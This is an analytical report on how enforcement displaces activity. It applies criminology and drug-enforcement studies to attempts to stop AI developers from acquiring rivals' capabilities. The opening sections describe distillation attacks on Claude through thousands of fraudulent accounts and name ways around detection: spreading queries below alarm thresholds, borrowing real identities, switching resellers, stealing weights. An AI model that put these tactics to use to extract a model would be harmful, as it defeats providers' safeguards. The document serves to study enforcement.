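# Displacement in enforcement: what happens to total capability transfer when one way of acquiring AI models is closed

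## What displacement is and how to measure it

Displacement occurs when tighter enforcement causes an activity to move to another place, time, supplier, method or product. The term comes from criminology and reflects an old doubt about policing, that a patrol on one corner may only send thieves to the next. The same doubt applies when a government or a rival developer tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) technology from a company. If an AI provider bans thousands of accounts that a competitor was using to copy its model, the copying through those accounts stops, but the competitor may still gain the same capability by another route.

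In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic reported that a new account replaced each one it banned. Counting bans therefore does not answer the main question, which is how much capability was transferred. Capability transfer means what a developer becomes able to do, or does sooner, because it drew on another developer's model or on restricted technology.

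### Acquisition channels

An acquisition channel is one way of obtaining a restricted good or capability. An AI developer has at least six.

A developer can train on a rival's outputs through distillation, which means sending prompts to the rival's model (the teacher), collecting the answers, and training another model (the student) on them. This works even on a closed model, whose provider keeps the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) private and gives users access only through its own service or a cloud company's. According to Anthropic, distillers want either good answers to train on directly or tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores.

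One way to acquire a model is to steal its weights. An intruder or insider who copies the file once has the whole model, without having to train a student model or send queries that the provider could monitor. The term "model extraction" covers both weight theft and distillation without the owner's permission.

A developer can obtain restricted chips by buying them through intermediaries or by smuggling them. The chips provide computing power to train its own model, but they don't reveal how a rival's model works. The developer still needs data, methods and people.

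A buyer can rent computing power from chips in another country. Only data crosses the border, so a rule that covers only chip shipments does not restrict this remote access.

It can hire a rival's staff. Engineers bring knowledge that no one wrote down, including which expensive experiments failed. Much of this is lawful, and it is very hard to count.

The developer can instead use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify under the terms of its licence. Using the model this way doesn't require an account, so there is no account to ban.

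Restricting one of these channels may also restrict another. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit both a laboratory's own training and its distillation of other models. If that is right, tightening the supply of chips would reduce distillation rather than push laboratories toward it.

The legal position differs by channel. Distillation is not illegal in itself. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls the technique widely used and legitimate. When a provider calls distillation unauthorised, it usually means that a customer broke the terms of use. Fortune (2026) reported the February allegations as a violation of "corporate law", but the company statement it quoted mentions only breaches of terms of service and regional access restrictions, not of any statute.

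### Kinds of displacement

The usual list of forms of displacement comes from Thomas Reppetto's 1976 article on crime prevention and displacement. *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (Gabor, 1981) uses the same list, in which offenders may move elsewhere, choose another time, pick different targets, change their tactics, or turn to another type of crime. The list describes offenders, but a trade in restricted goods also has buyers, who can switch product or supplier. The table below adds those two forms.

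| What changes | In ordinary crime | For an AI developer (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Dealers move to the next street | The developer rents chips in a country outside the rule |
| Time | Burglars wait until the patrol leaves | It spreads its queries over months to stay below an alarm |
| Target | Car thieves take models without locks | It queries a different provider's model |
| Method | Burglars find another way into the same houses | It borrows real identities instead of inventing them |
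| Offence | Pickpockets turn to shoplifting | It gives up distillation and steals weights |
| Product | Users switch to another drug | It settles for an open-weight model |
| Supplier | Users find another dealer | It buys access from another reseller |

The standard example of a change of target comes from Britain, which required steering column locks on all new cars from 1970. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types*, new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant because thieves moved to older cars. The center presents this as one of the few documented cases in which displacement wiped out most of the gain, at least in the short run.

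A change of supplier may not count as displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* reserves the word for offenders who adapt, and uses "replacement" when new offenders take over from those the police arrested. American Prohibition was largely replacement. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman 2006) describes how most legal producers of alcohol left the trade and firms better at evading or bribing the police took over. The distinction hardly matters for measuring how much people still drank. The same is true for resellers of AI access, because a developer that buys from a new reseller gets the same answers as before.

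Displacement can also change how harmful the activity is, which a simple count does not measure. Criminologists call displacement benign when the new activity does less harm than the old, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when it does more.

Enforcement sometimes has the opposite effect to displacement, and crime also falls beyond the places, people, offences or times that a measure targeted. Clarke and Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994). In one case from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a university installed a camera over its parking lots, and thefts and vandalism fell from 138 incidents in the year before to 65 in the year after. The one lot outside the camera's view improved as much as the other three.

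Clarke and Weisburd distinguish two mechanisms. Deterrence spreads when people overestimate the risk of being caught. A British bus company fitted live cameras to two of its 80 double-deckers and dummies to three more, and vandalism dropped across the whole fleet. Discouragement spreads when the effort no longer seems worth the reward. On a British housing estate, replacing coin-fed gas and electricity meters in homes that burglars had already hit lowered the risk of burglary for every home, probably because they could no longer count on finding cash. Both mechanisms could affect AI developers. If a laboratory learns that one provider traced accounts to named researchers, it may become more careful with every provider.

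### The arithmetic of a net effect

Let qᵢ be the quantity that a developer obtains through channel i, and vᵢ the usefulness of one unit of it. Total transfer is

T = Σ vᵢqᵢ

Now enforcement tightens channel 1, and q₁ changes by Δq₁, a negative number. The diversion ratio D₁ⱼ is the share of the lost activity that reappears in channel j. (Competition economists use a similar ratio in merger cases, to estimate where one shop's customers would go if it raised its prices.) Channel j grows by D₁ⱼ times the loss, each unit is worth vⱼ, and the changes add up to

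ΔT = v₁Δq₁ × (1 − Σⱼ D₁ⱼvⱼ/v₁)

The first part is the damage to the targeted channel. The sum inside the bracket is the fraction of that damage that the other channels undo.

Suppose a developer obtains 100 units through one channel, each with a usefulness of 1. Enforcement removes 60 of them, and 45 of those reappear in a second channel, so the diversion ratio is 0.75. Each unit in the second channel has a usefulness of only 0.6, so the developer regains 45 × 0.6 = 27. Its total usefulness falls from 100 to 67, and displacement has undone 45% of the initial loss of 60.

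Measuring only the first channel would show a fall of 60%. Counting units in both channels without weighting them would show 85 left, a fall of 15%. Weighting the units gives the correct figure, a fall of 33%. Unweighted counts are common, and they work well enough where the old and new activity are alike. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses one to explain net reduction. In its example, crimes fall by 100 in a target area and rise by 50 in a comparison area, for a net reduction of 50.

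Weighting by usefulness can also reverse the result. If the second channel had a usefulness of 1.4, the 45 displaced units would be worth 63, and the total would rise to 103. Something like this could happen if bans on distillation pushed a determined developer into stealing model weights, which give it far more per attempt. The diversion ratio is negative when the other channel shrinks too. This happens with diffusion of benefits, and when one channel depends on another, as distillation may depend on chips.

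Coverage, the share of usable channels to which a restriction applies at the same time, matters for the same reason. A restriction directly lowers the diversion ratio if it also reaches the channel where most of the lost activity would have gone. One that covers five channels but misses a sixth that works well may achieve little.

The method is weakest in its inputs, because nobody publishes diversion ratios for AI models and usefulness depends on what the developer already has. The formula is still useful because it shows that anyone who cites a fall in the targeted channel as the net effect is assuming every diversion ratio is zero.

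### What happens to the price

The diversion ratio describes where activity goes. Why buyers keep looking, when they could give up, depends partly on how they respond to price. Here Becker and colleagues offer the standard account. They model a competitive trade in drugs in which the price equals the cost of bringing a unit to market. Seizures, prison terms and the expense of hiding all raise that cost, so enforcement raises the price, and consumption falls. How far it falls depends on the elasticity of demand, ε: the percentage change in quantity for each 1% rise in price, a negative number. For small changes, buyers' total spending R moves with the unit cost c according to

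ΔR = (1 + ε)Δc

where Δ stands for a percentage change. If ε lies between 0 and −1, demand is inelastic and spending rises as enforcement gets tougher.

Say buyers take 1,000 units at $10 each, $10,000 in all, and enforcement pushes the price up by 20%, to $12. With an elasticity of −0.5 they cut their purchases by 10%, to 900 units, and spend $10,800. Enforcement has reduced consumption and enlarged the trade. With an elasticity of −1.5 they would buy 700 units and spend $8,400, and the trade would shrink on both counts. (The formula gives +10% and −10% for spending; the worked figures differ because a 20% rise is not small.)

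Becker and colleagues report that estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs center on about one-half in absolute value. They warn that none of these estimates is reliable, because data on prices and quantities are scarce, and that addicts probably respond more to price in the long run than in the short run. If the true figure is near one-half, enforcement draws resources into the drug business. As penalties rise, suppliers spend more on avoiding detection, and those who escape earn more because the price has risen to cover the losses of those who are caught.

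Estimating displacement requires distinguishing the elasticity of demand for a single channel from the elasticity of demand for the capability itself. A developer may be highly sensitive to the price of one reseller's accounts, because other resellers offer the same thing, but hardly sensitive to the price of the capability. Enforcement against that reseller would then stop purchases through that channel but barely reduce total capability transfer. A study that measured demand in only one channel would find it elastic and greatly overestimate how much enforcement reduces the total.

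### Why copied information is different

The drug model assumes that each unit sold is consumed, so someone who uses a gram of cocaine has to buy another. But a developer that collects answers from a rival's model can keep them, train this year's model and next year's on them, and pass them on to other laboratories at almost no cost. Banning the developer's account stops it from collecting new answers but, unlike a drug seizure, doesn't take away what it already has.

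The second difference is that additional data bring diminishing returns: each further batch teaches the student less than the one before, because it increasingly repeats what the student has already learned. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the gain in capability from n exchanges follows the logarithmic curve

G(n) = ln(1 + n/100,000)

No measurement stands behind this curve or its constant. It only shows what follows if returns diminish in roughly this way. For a developer that would otherwise have collected 10 million exchanges, the results are:

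| Exchanges obtained | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 100% |
| 5 million | 85% |
| 1 million | 52% |
| 100,000 | 15% |

If enforcement halves this developer's queries, the developer loses 15% of what it would have gained. Enforcement has to remove nine-tenths of the queries to take away about half the gain. Applying the same curve to the earlier worked example, if the 100 units are 10 million exchanges, the developer ends up with the equivalent of 6.7 million, a third less, but keeps about 91% of the gain. Assuming a fixed usefulness per unit is therefore only an approximation, which is tolerable for small changes but becomes poor when the changes are large.

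A developer's position on the curve matters as much as the curve's shape. A developer that would have collected only 100,000 exchanges but gets 50,000 loses about two-fifths of its gain. On this reasoning, early enforcement is worth more than late enforcement.

Two things could break the pattern. A provider may release a stronger model, from which the student can learn new things, so that more data again brings large gains. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Some skills may also appear only after a minimum amount of data, and a cut that keeps the developer below that minimum would remove almost all of the benefit. Which of these cases applies has to be measured, and the answer may differ between skills such as coding and mathematics.

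The loss may also be a delay. Suppose a developer would need ten months to reach some level of capability on its own, but only four with a rival's outputs. The transfer saves it six months. If enforcement stretches the four months to six, the transfer has shrunk by a third, even though the developer still reaches the same level. Testing in month five would show a large effect from enforcement, but by month eleven the effect would have disappeared. Any claim about the net effect on capability therefore needs a date, and a developer's eventual success doesn't prove that enforcement failed. A two-month delay may matter in a field where the leading models change every few months.

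### How a study can detect it

To identify displacement, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened in the other channels without the enforcement. For example, a rise in crime in a neighboring area is weak evidence of displacement, because crime may have been rising everywhere.

Gabor's own study shows how comparing participants with non-participants can mislead. In Nepean, a township near Ottawa, householders joined a scheme in which they engraved identification numbers on their property and put warning stickers on their doors. Over the following eighteen months, burglars hit none of the participating homes and struck 34 times among the rest. This difference alone doesn't show that the scheme protected some homes and displaced burglaries onto others, because the households that joined had already suffered fewer than half as many burglaries before it began (1.65 per 1,000 dwellings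 in an average quarter, against 3.64), probably because more cautious people had signed up. Such a study needs at least a before-and-after comparison within each group. Gabor made one and still found signs of a shift towards unprotected homes, though the number of burglaries was small.

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, turned the comparison into a standard measure, the weighted displacement quotient. It uses three areas: the target area A, where the police act; a buffer area B, to which crime would most plausibly move; and a control area C, which tracks the general trend. With 0 for the period before and 1 for the period during or after, the quotient as Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (2011), write it is

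WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The denominator measures success in the target area, and the numerator measures what happened in the buffer. If the target area improved, a positive value indicates diffusion of benefits, and a value between 0 and −1 indicates displacement smaller than the direct effect. A value near −1 means the programme had no net benefit, and a value below −1 means it did net harm.

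Suppose crimes in the target area fall from 200 to 100, those in the buffer rise from 200 to 220, and those in the control area stay at 400. The quotient is 0.05 divided by −0.25, or −0.2, which means displacement cancelled a fifth of the gain. If crimes in the control area had instead risen from 400 to 440, the same 20 extra crimes in the buffer would match the trend, and the quotient would be 0. When the control area is stable, the quotient with its sign reversed is equivalent to a diversion ratio for one channel, with every crime weighted equally.

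Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*, stresses that the weighted displacement quotient is descriptive and can indicate the presence of displacement, but not its absolute size. The quotient also has no test of statistical significance. Ratcliffe and Breen try to fill this gap with separate tests, and a later, related measure, the weighted displacement difference, has its own test statistic, as ArcGIS's *Weighted Displacement Difference Tool Reference* explains. Researchers must also use judgement in choosing the buffer. If they extend it across a river or a busy road that offenders seldom cross, they count crimes that have nothing to do with the operation.

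Even a careful study may miss displacement. In *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* (1995), Weisburd and Green used data from a policing experiment in Minneapolis to look for displacement in the two blocks around each of 20 spots where emergency calls about crime had fallen significantly. Thirteen of these were among the 55 spots assigned extra patrols, and seven were from the comparison group. At one spot a change of 49 calls was significant, but the surrounding blocks produced 1,116 such calls in a year, so a change of 49 there would be hard to detect. Displacement and diffusion of equal size would also cancel out and look like no effect. Weisburd and Green concluded that studies of this type are biased towards finding no displacement.

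Displacement is even harder to detect when it scatters across different kinds of crime. The criminologist Ken Pease, quoted by Clarke and Weisburd, imagined some burglars turning to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, in which case even total displacement would be undetectable. The EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) adds that the new activity may fall outside the district or remit of the police who are watching for it.

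Natural experiments, in which an event closes one channel for reasons unrelated to the trend under study, avoid part of the problem. When Germany introduced helmet laws for motorcyclists, motorcycle thefts fell because a thief without a helmet now stood out. The laws were not a response to a wave of theft, so it is unlikely that thefts were simply returning to normal after a temporary peak. Clarke and Weisburd report that researchers looked at the nearest substitutes and found no substantial shift to stealing cars or bicycles.

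Most of this work concerns movement from one place to another. Ratcliffe and Breen mention a rare exception, a 2008 study by Yang of customs enforcement in the Philippines, which found that importers mainly changed their method of evading duty. AI models resemble the customs case. The buffer for a closed model is whatever a developer would turn to next, such as a competing provider, another reseller or an open-weight model. A control might be a group of developers whom the bans did not affect, but such a group is hard to find when there are few developers and all of them can download the same published weights.

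Counts of seizures or bans cannot replace any of this. The number of accounts that a provider bans is the number of offending accounts multiplied by the share it detects. If it bans 1,000 accounts one month and 2,000 the next, offending accounts may have doubled from 10,000 to 20,000, with 10% detected each month, or halved from 10,000 to 5,000, with detection rising from 10% to 40%. Gabor describes a related problem, spurious displacement, in which recorded crime shifts from one offence to another because the police have changed what they pursue. Perfect detection would make the ban count match the number of offending accounts, but the count would still omit every answer that the developer had already saved and every query that it sent elsewhere.

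## Policing crime hot spots

About half of a city's crime happens at a few street corners, blocks and addresses, which criminologists call hot spots. Even the worst neighbourhoods have streets with almost no crime. Hot-spot policing sends officers to the hot spots instead of spreading them evenly across the city. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 176 American police departments, nearly nine in ten of which used the approach against violent crime.

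Researchers have tested dozens of times whether policing a hot spot moves crime to nearby streets, and in most of the tests it did not. Critics had expected it to, since an addict who needs money for heroin still needs it when a patrol car parks outside.

### The Jersey City study

Most early studies were designed to measure whether a patrol worked. They looked for displacement afterwards, with the weaknesses that Weisburd and Green had pointed out. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) describe what they believe was the first study to make displacement its main subject. They ran it in Jersey City, New Jersey, and published it in a journal in 2006 as *Does crime just move around the corner*.

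They chose sites where displacement had a good chance of showing up. They looked for crimes that people commit for money, assuming those offenders would feel pressure to carry on elsewhere. They rejected places with a physical barrier around them, and places where the surrounding area already had so much crime that a little more would go unnoticed. They kept two sites, one for street prostitution and one for drugs and violence, and dropped a third, for burglary, because the police didn't carry out the plan consistently. Around each site they drew two catchment areas, one on the adjacent blocks and one further out. Officers carried maps and had to justify any arrest they made in a catchment area, so that the extra policing wouldn't spill into it.

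Enforcement was heavy at both sites. At the drug site, a nine-officer narcotics squad worked an area that previously had two officers, and prosecutors fast-tracked the cases of 21 repeat violent offenders. At the prostitution site, the police assigned two full-time officers, ran seven sting operations against clients, fenced off a wooded lot and worked with groups that offered drug treatment.

Twelve trained observers made more than 6,000 observations before, during and after the operation, each covering a single block for 20 minutes. Prostitution at the target site fell by almost 70% in the first month, from three incidents per observation to one. It did not rise in the catchment areas, and after adjustment for the citywide trend it fell by 63% on the adjacent blocks and 55% further out. Drug activity fell by 55% at its target site in the first month. The adjusted falls in the drug site's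 catchment areas ranged from 33% to 80%, but drug activity there was too low to begin with for the falls to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The research team also interviewed 98 people arrested at the two sites. Only three prostitutes and six drug arrestees said they had moved their business, about one in ten of each group. Most lived close to where they worked. One prostitute explained that she could always find someone to help her in an area she knew. Drug sellers feared the people who already worked the other corners: "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf."

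These interviews probably understate movement, because the team met only people whom the police had caught in the target areas, which excluded any dealer who had left for good. The observers' counts don't have that problem, but they covered only what happened on the street. Weisburd and colleagues learned from the interviews that it was not uncommon for offenders to stay in the area and change their methods. Some prostitutes arranged meetings with clients in advance so that they didn't have to stand outside, and others worked very late at night or very early in the morning. Weisburd and colleagues argue that total activity still probably fell, which is plausible, but the 70% fall was in visible prostitution, and the fall in all prostitution must have been smaller.

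The improvement in the catchment areas has at least two explanations. Offenders didn't know where the operation stopped, so they may have assumed that the next block was just as risky. Some offenders were in jail or had given up crime, and they had presumably been committing crimes in the catchment areas too. The second explanation applies only if the police remove offenders, not if a patrol just scares them off.

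### Counting displacement across studies

One careful study of two sites can't settle how common displacement is. Guerette and Bowers (2009) went through 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit in a particular setting, such as better locks, cameras or redesigned streets. Most evaluations allowed several checks, for instance one for movement to nearby streets and another for a switch to other offences. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives their results by type:

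| Type of change | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion look equally likely in the bottom row, the one people usually cite, only because of the reassuring results on geography in the first row. In the 300 checks on offence, target, method and time combined, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion only 17%.

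The percentages show how often reviewers saw any displacement, so 26% does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crime came back. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that the figures are a general guide. Only thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare displacement to nearby areas with the original gain. In those studies, the displacement was smaller than the gain on average.

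The main source on hot-spot policing is the review by Braga and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. The review covers 65 studies containing 78 tests, and 27 of the studies assigned places to treatment at random. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the 78 tests. The average effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation, and smaller in the randomised studies. Researchers looked for displacement or diffusion in 46 of the tests, and overall the surrounding areas improved.

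Results vary considerably around the average. Foot patrols in Philadelphia cut violent street crime by 23% and displaced some of it nearby, though less than they prevented. In Jacksonville, Florida, a programme aimed at the causes of violence at each hot spot cut street violence by 33%, also with some displacement. In Buenos Aires, police guarded certain sites around the clock after a terrorist attack. Car theft on the guarded blocks fell by 75%, and the researchers found no increase one or two blocks away. Because the guards were posted for reasons unrelated to car theft, this is close to a natural experiment.

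Two blocks is a typical distance in this literature, and a short one. A thief with a car can go much further.

### The Bogotá experiment

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Colombia. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019 working paper; journal version 2021) describes an experiment with the city of Bogotá on 1,919 street segments, each the stretch between two intersections. The city chose 756 segments at random and raised their patrol time from 92 minutes a day to 169 for eight months. It also chose 201 for better lighting and cleaning, and 75 segments received both. The city added no officers, so those already on duty spent more of their time on the chosen streets.

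The researchers had crime records for every street in the city and followed 77,848 other street segments within 250 metres of the experimental ones. They grouped the untreated streets by whether the nearest treated street was under 250 metres away, 250 to 500 metres away, or farther. If crime had moved, the nearest group should have looked worse than the others. Once they knew how far the spillover reached, they could compare the treated streets with streets beyond it. Comparing treated streets with their untreated neighbours would have counted any displaced crime twice, as a fall on the treated street and a rise on the comparison street.

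By the main estimate, the programme prevented only about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets. Across the city, reported crime rose by about 800, or 2%. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but Blattman and colleagues conclude that they can rule out a citywide reduction of more than 2–3%.

Property crimes rose by 990 across the city, while violent crimes fell by 177, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Each change alone could be chance, but the difference between them is statistically significant. Blattman and colleagues suggest that motive explains the difference. A thief sent away by a patrol still wants money, so he steals somewhere else, but a man who would have stabbed someone in an argument outside a bar may have calmed down by the time he gets home.

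### Who had the statistical power?

The Bogotá and American results may differ partly because most of the American studies could not have detected an effect like the one found in Bogotá. If the programme prevented 100 crimes on treated streets and the city still had 800 more, about 900 must have appeared elsewhere. Spread over the 77,848 nearby segments, that is one extra crime for every 86 or so segments in eight months. The median hot-spot study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. With 20 blocks around each, researchers would have to detect about seven extra crimes across 600 blocks. Blattman and colleagues think that all the earlier studies together are almost certainly compatible with large harmful spillovers. They also concede that among the nine better studies, those with more than 15 comparison places, six pointed to diffusion and three to displacement.

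In Bogotá, the best estimates imply nine new crimes for each one prevented, which is too many for displacement to explain unless thieves committed far more crimes after they moved. The true figures are probably some way from these estimates. The ceiling of 2–3% is also loose. If 800 crimes are 2% of the city's total, the city recorded about 40,000, and the ceiling is 800 to 1,200 crimes, many times the number prevented on the treated streets. The direct effect was so small that even an experiment on nearly 2,000 streets had trouble measuring the net effect, and the data leave room for a modest diffusion of benefits as well as for displacement.

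Braga and colleagues, who include Bogotá in their review, also think contamination was very likely, because treated and untreated segments lay side by side on the study's map. The distance bands were meant to solve this problem, so the objection isn't decisive, although having the streets so close together does make the estimates less precise. They also criticize the study for grouping robbery, a violent crime, with property crime and for leaving out thefts from the person. That criticism bears directly on the most interesting result. Still, a robber wants money as much as a burglar does, so the explanation from motive might hold even if the crimes were misclassified.

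The two cities also tested different interventions. Jersey City sent in a task force, prosecuted offenders and changed the places themselves, while Bogotá added 77 minutes a day of ordinary patrol. On the 75 streets that received both patrols and city services, reported crime fell by 57%, which suggests that a more intensive intervention would have reduced crime further. But Blattman and colleagues distrust the figure because it is based on so few streets and varies with the estimation method.

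### Why some offenders move

Evidence from other places only partly supports the explanation from motive. It fits Mexico, where drug trafficking, a crime with a very sustained motive, moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. It also fits Newark, New Jersey, where a police operation reduced assaults and shootings beyond its borders but displaced robbery. It does not explain why burglary fell in the blocks surrounding the targeted area in Camden while vehicle crime moved into them, since both are usually committed for gain. In Mesa, Arizona, patrols with number-plate readers appear to have displaced disorder and offences against people, which the theory predicts would not move. The theory also predicts that car thieves in Buenos Aires would move to nearby streets, since they had a strong motive to keep stealing.

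An offender needs the ability to continue as well as the motive, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds two conditions, familiarity and opportunity. Offenders prefer places near where they live, work or shop, because they know the exits and can judge the risks, and they prefer methods they have already used. Displacement therefore becomes less likely with distance from the original spot. A dealer is also tied to his corner because his customers know to find him there and his rivals control the other corners. Even a determined offender needs time to scout a new area or learn a new technique, and he commits fewer crimes while he does.

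A small obstacle may be enough to stop people with a weak motive. When London police closed streets to traffic and patrolled a prostitution market heavily, few of the women appeared to relocate. Researchers learned that many had taken up the work only because it was an easy way to make money, and that many of them quit once it became harder.

When police in Rajasthan, India, set up roadblocks to catch drunk drivers, the drivers took other routes, as Blattman and colleagues recount. They had almost nothing to lose by changing routes. Yet Braga and colleagues list the same experiment as a success, with 17% fewer accidents at night and 25% fewer deaths.

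## Coca, methamphetamine ingredients and reformulated OxyContin

Most hot-spot studies looked for crime that had moved a block or two. Drug enforcement can push coca growing into another region and smugglers onto another road, and it can lead manufacturers to switch ingredients and users to switch drugs. Economists have studied each of these shifts, sometimes using a diplomatic dispute or a close election as a natural experiment.

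### Coca fields and the balloon effect

Drug-policy analysts call the movement of coca growing from one region to another the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge somewhere else. The usual example comes from the 1990s, when farmers in Peru and Bolivia grew less coca, the raw material of cocaine, and farmers in Colombia grew more. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because armed groups were moving into the Colombian trade in the same years and cultivation there might have grown anyway.

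Comparing regions within one country doesn't solve the problem, because governments spray the places with the most coca. A simple comparison therefore makes aerial spraying look as if it encourages cultivation. Some earlier studies of Colombia found this pattern, and others found no effect.

Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, in *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (2017), avoided the problem by using a dispute between Colombia and Ecuador. Under Plan Colombia, a joint anti-drug programme with the United States, planes sprayed an average of 128,000 hectares a year with the weedkiller glyphosate. Ecuador complained that the spraying harmed people, livestock and legal crops on its side of the border. In 2006 Colombia promised not to spray within 10 km of the frontier. It broke the promise at the end of that year, but it sprayed the strip much less than before and stopped completely in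 2008, when Ecuador sued in the International Court of Justice. The position of the 10 km line was unrelated to how much coca grew on either side of it.

The researchers divided the land within 20 km of the border into almost 11,000 squares of one square kilometre. Satellite images showed how much coca each square contained at the end of every year from 2000 to 2010. One method, a regression discontinuity, compares squares just inside the 10 km line with squares just outside it. Planes were about 10 percentage points more likely to spray the squares outside, and farmers there planted about 0.3 hectares less coca per square. Before 2006, neither spraying nor cultivation differed across the line. The other method compares changes after 2006 in the whole exempt strip with changes in similar squares 10 to 20 km from the border, and gives a reduction of 0.22 hectares.

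A square kilometre contains 100 hectares, so Mejía and colleagues treat a 10-point difference in the chance of spraying as 10 extra hectares sprayed. On that basis, it takes 33 to 45 hectares of spraying a year to remove one hectare of coca. The conversion assumes that planes covered every hectare of any square they sprayed, but the programme was probably too small for that. In 2006 and 2007, planes sprayed about a fifth of the squares outside the line. Covering those squares completely would have meant spraying more than 100,000 hectares a year, but the planes averaged only about 64,000 in the whole of the two border departments. Each hectare they actually sprayed therefore probably removed more coca than the published ratio implies.

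Relocation biases the estimate in the opposite direction. A farmer who gives up a hectare on the sprayed side and plants one on the exempt side widens the gap between the two sides by two hectares, although total cultivation has not changed. The Bogotá researchers designed their comparison to avoid the same kind of double counting. Mejía and colleagues think farmers probably did move some coca across the line, so they treat their figure as an upper limit.

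Their evidence on how much coca relocated is indirect. Spraying had no effect on whether a square contained any coca, so growers on the exempt side seem to have planted more in squares that already had some rather than in new ones. The estimate is also larger close to the line, where moving is easiest, than across the wider strips. Some relocation would produce that pattern, although the two methods also measure slightly different things. Coca that moved further away, to another part of Colombia or to Peru, would count in this study as eliminated, so the balloon effect over long distances remains unmeasured.

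Farmers could also stay where they were and protect the crop. Molasses on the leaves stops the herbicide from soaking in, and a bush grows back in a few months if the farmer cuts its stem within hours of the spraying.

Even a lasting fall in cultivation may hardly affect cocaine users. Traffickers can use better chemicals to get more cocaine from each hectare, buy from other countries or improve their transport. The leaf also makes up so little of the final price of cocaine that a more expensive leaf barely changes what users pay. Mejía and colleagues use an estimate that cutting Colombian cultivation by 1% reduces the cocaine in consumer markets by 0.0025%. On that estimate, the United States would have to spend at least $20 million a year on spraying to keep 12.5 kg of cocaine off its market. This works out to $1.6 million per kilogram, more than ten times the retail price. Mejía and colleagues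 put the cost per kilogram at $175,000 for seizures in Colombia and $8,250 for treatment of American users. The spraying figure depends heavily on the 0.0025% estimate, which comes from an economic model, not observed consumption.

### Trafficking routes in Mexico

Smugglers can switch routes more easily than farmers can move their crops. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied what happened when Mexican municipalities elected mayors from the conservative National Action Party (PAN), which led the country's crackdown on trafficking. Because places that elect PAN mayors may differ from other places in many ways, Dell compared municipalities where the PAN candidate barely won with those where the candidate barely lost. When a few votes decide an election, the winner is almost a matter of chance, so later differences between the two groups probably come from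 the mayor's policies.

Drug-related violence rose substantially after narrow PAN victories, and most of it was people in the drug trade killing each other. Dell's evidence suggests that the crackdowns weakened the traffickers who controlled a municipality, and that rivals then fought to take it over.

To find out where the drugs went, Dell modeled trafficking routes through the Mexican road network to the United States. In the model, a PAN victory makes a municipality harder to pass through, so some traffickers take another route. Dell used these new routes to predict which municipalities would receive the diverted traffic. Violence did increase along those routes.

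With the model, a researcher can find displacement well beyond a buffer zone, since the best alternative to a blocked highway may be a road in another state. Naming the likely places in advance also prevents the researcher from picking whichever ones happened to get worse.

Dell found that violence rose both where the mayors cracked down and along the roads that traffickers used instead, which shows that displacement can add to the harm without adding to the amount of drugs trafficked. The findings don't establish how much reached the United States.

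### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Methamphetamine is a synthetic stimulant, so there are no fields to spray. However, most recipes need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine as a precursor, or starting ingredient. Small laboratories can turn these precursors into methamphetamine, but they can't easily make the precursors because that takes a large industrial plant.

In mid-1995 the American government acted against suppliers of these chemicals. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the consequences in a paper published in 2009:

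| Measure | Initial change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Close to earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | Close to earlier level within 18 months |
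| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Close to earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people arrested also fell, by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial reduction in property or violent crime.

An observer who tracked only the price would have concluded that the shortage ended after four months, when the drug was still weaker than before and hospitals were still admitting fewer users. An observer who checked any of these measures two years later would have found the market almost back to normal and might have called the operation a failure. Both would have missed most of the benefit. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the country avoided the equivalent of four and a half months of admissions at the old rate. The true recovery was surely less regular, but researchers can measure both the size and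 the length of a temporary shortage.

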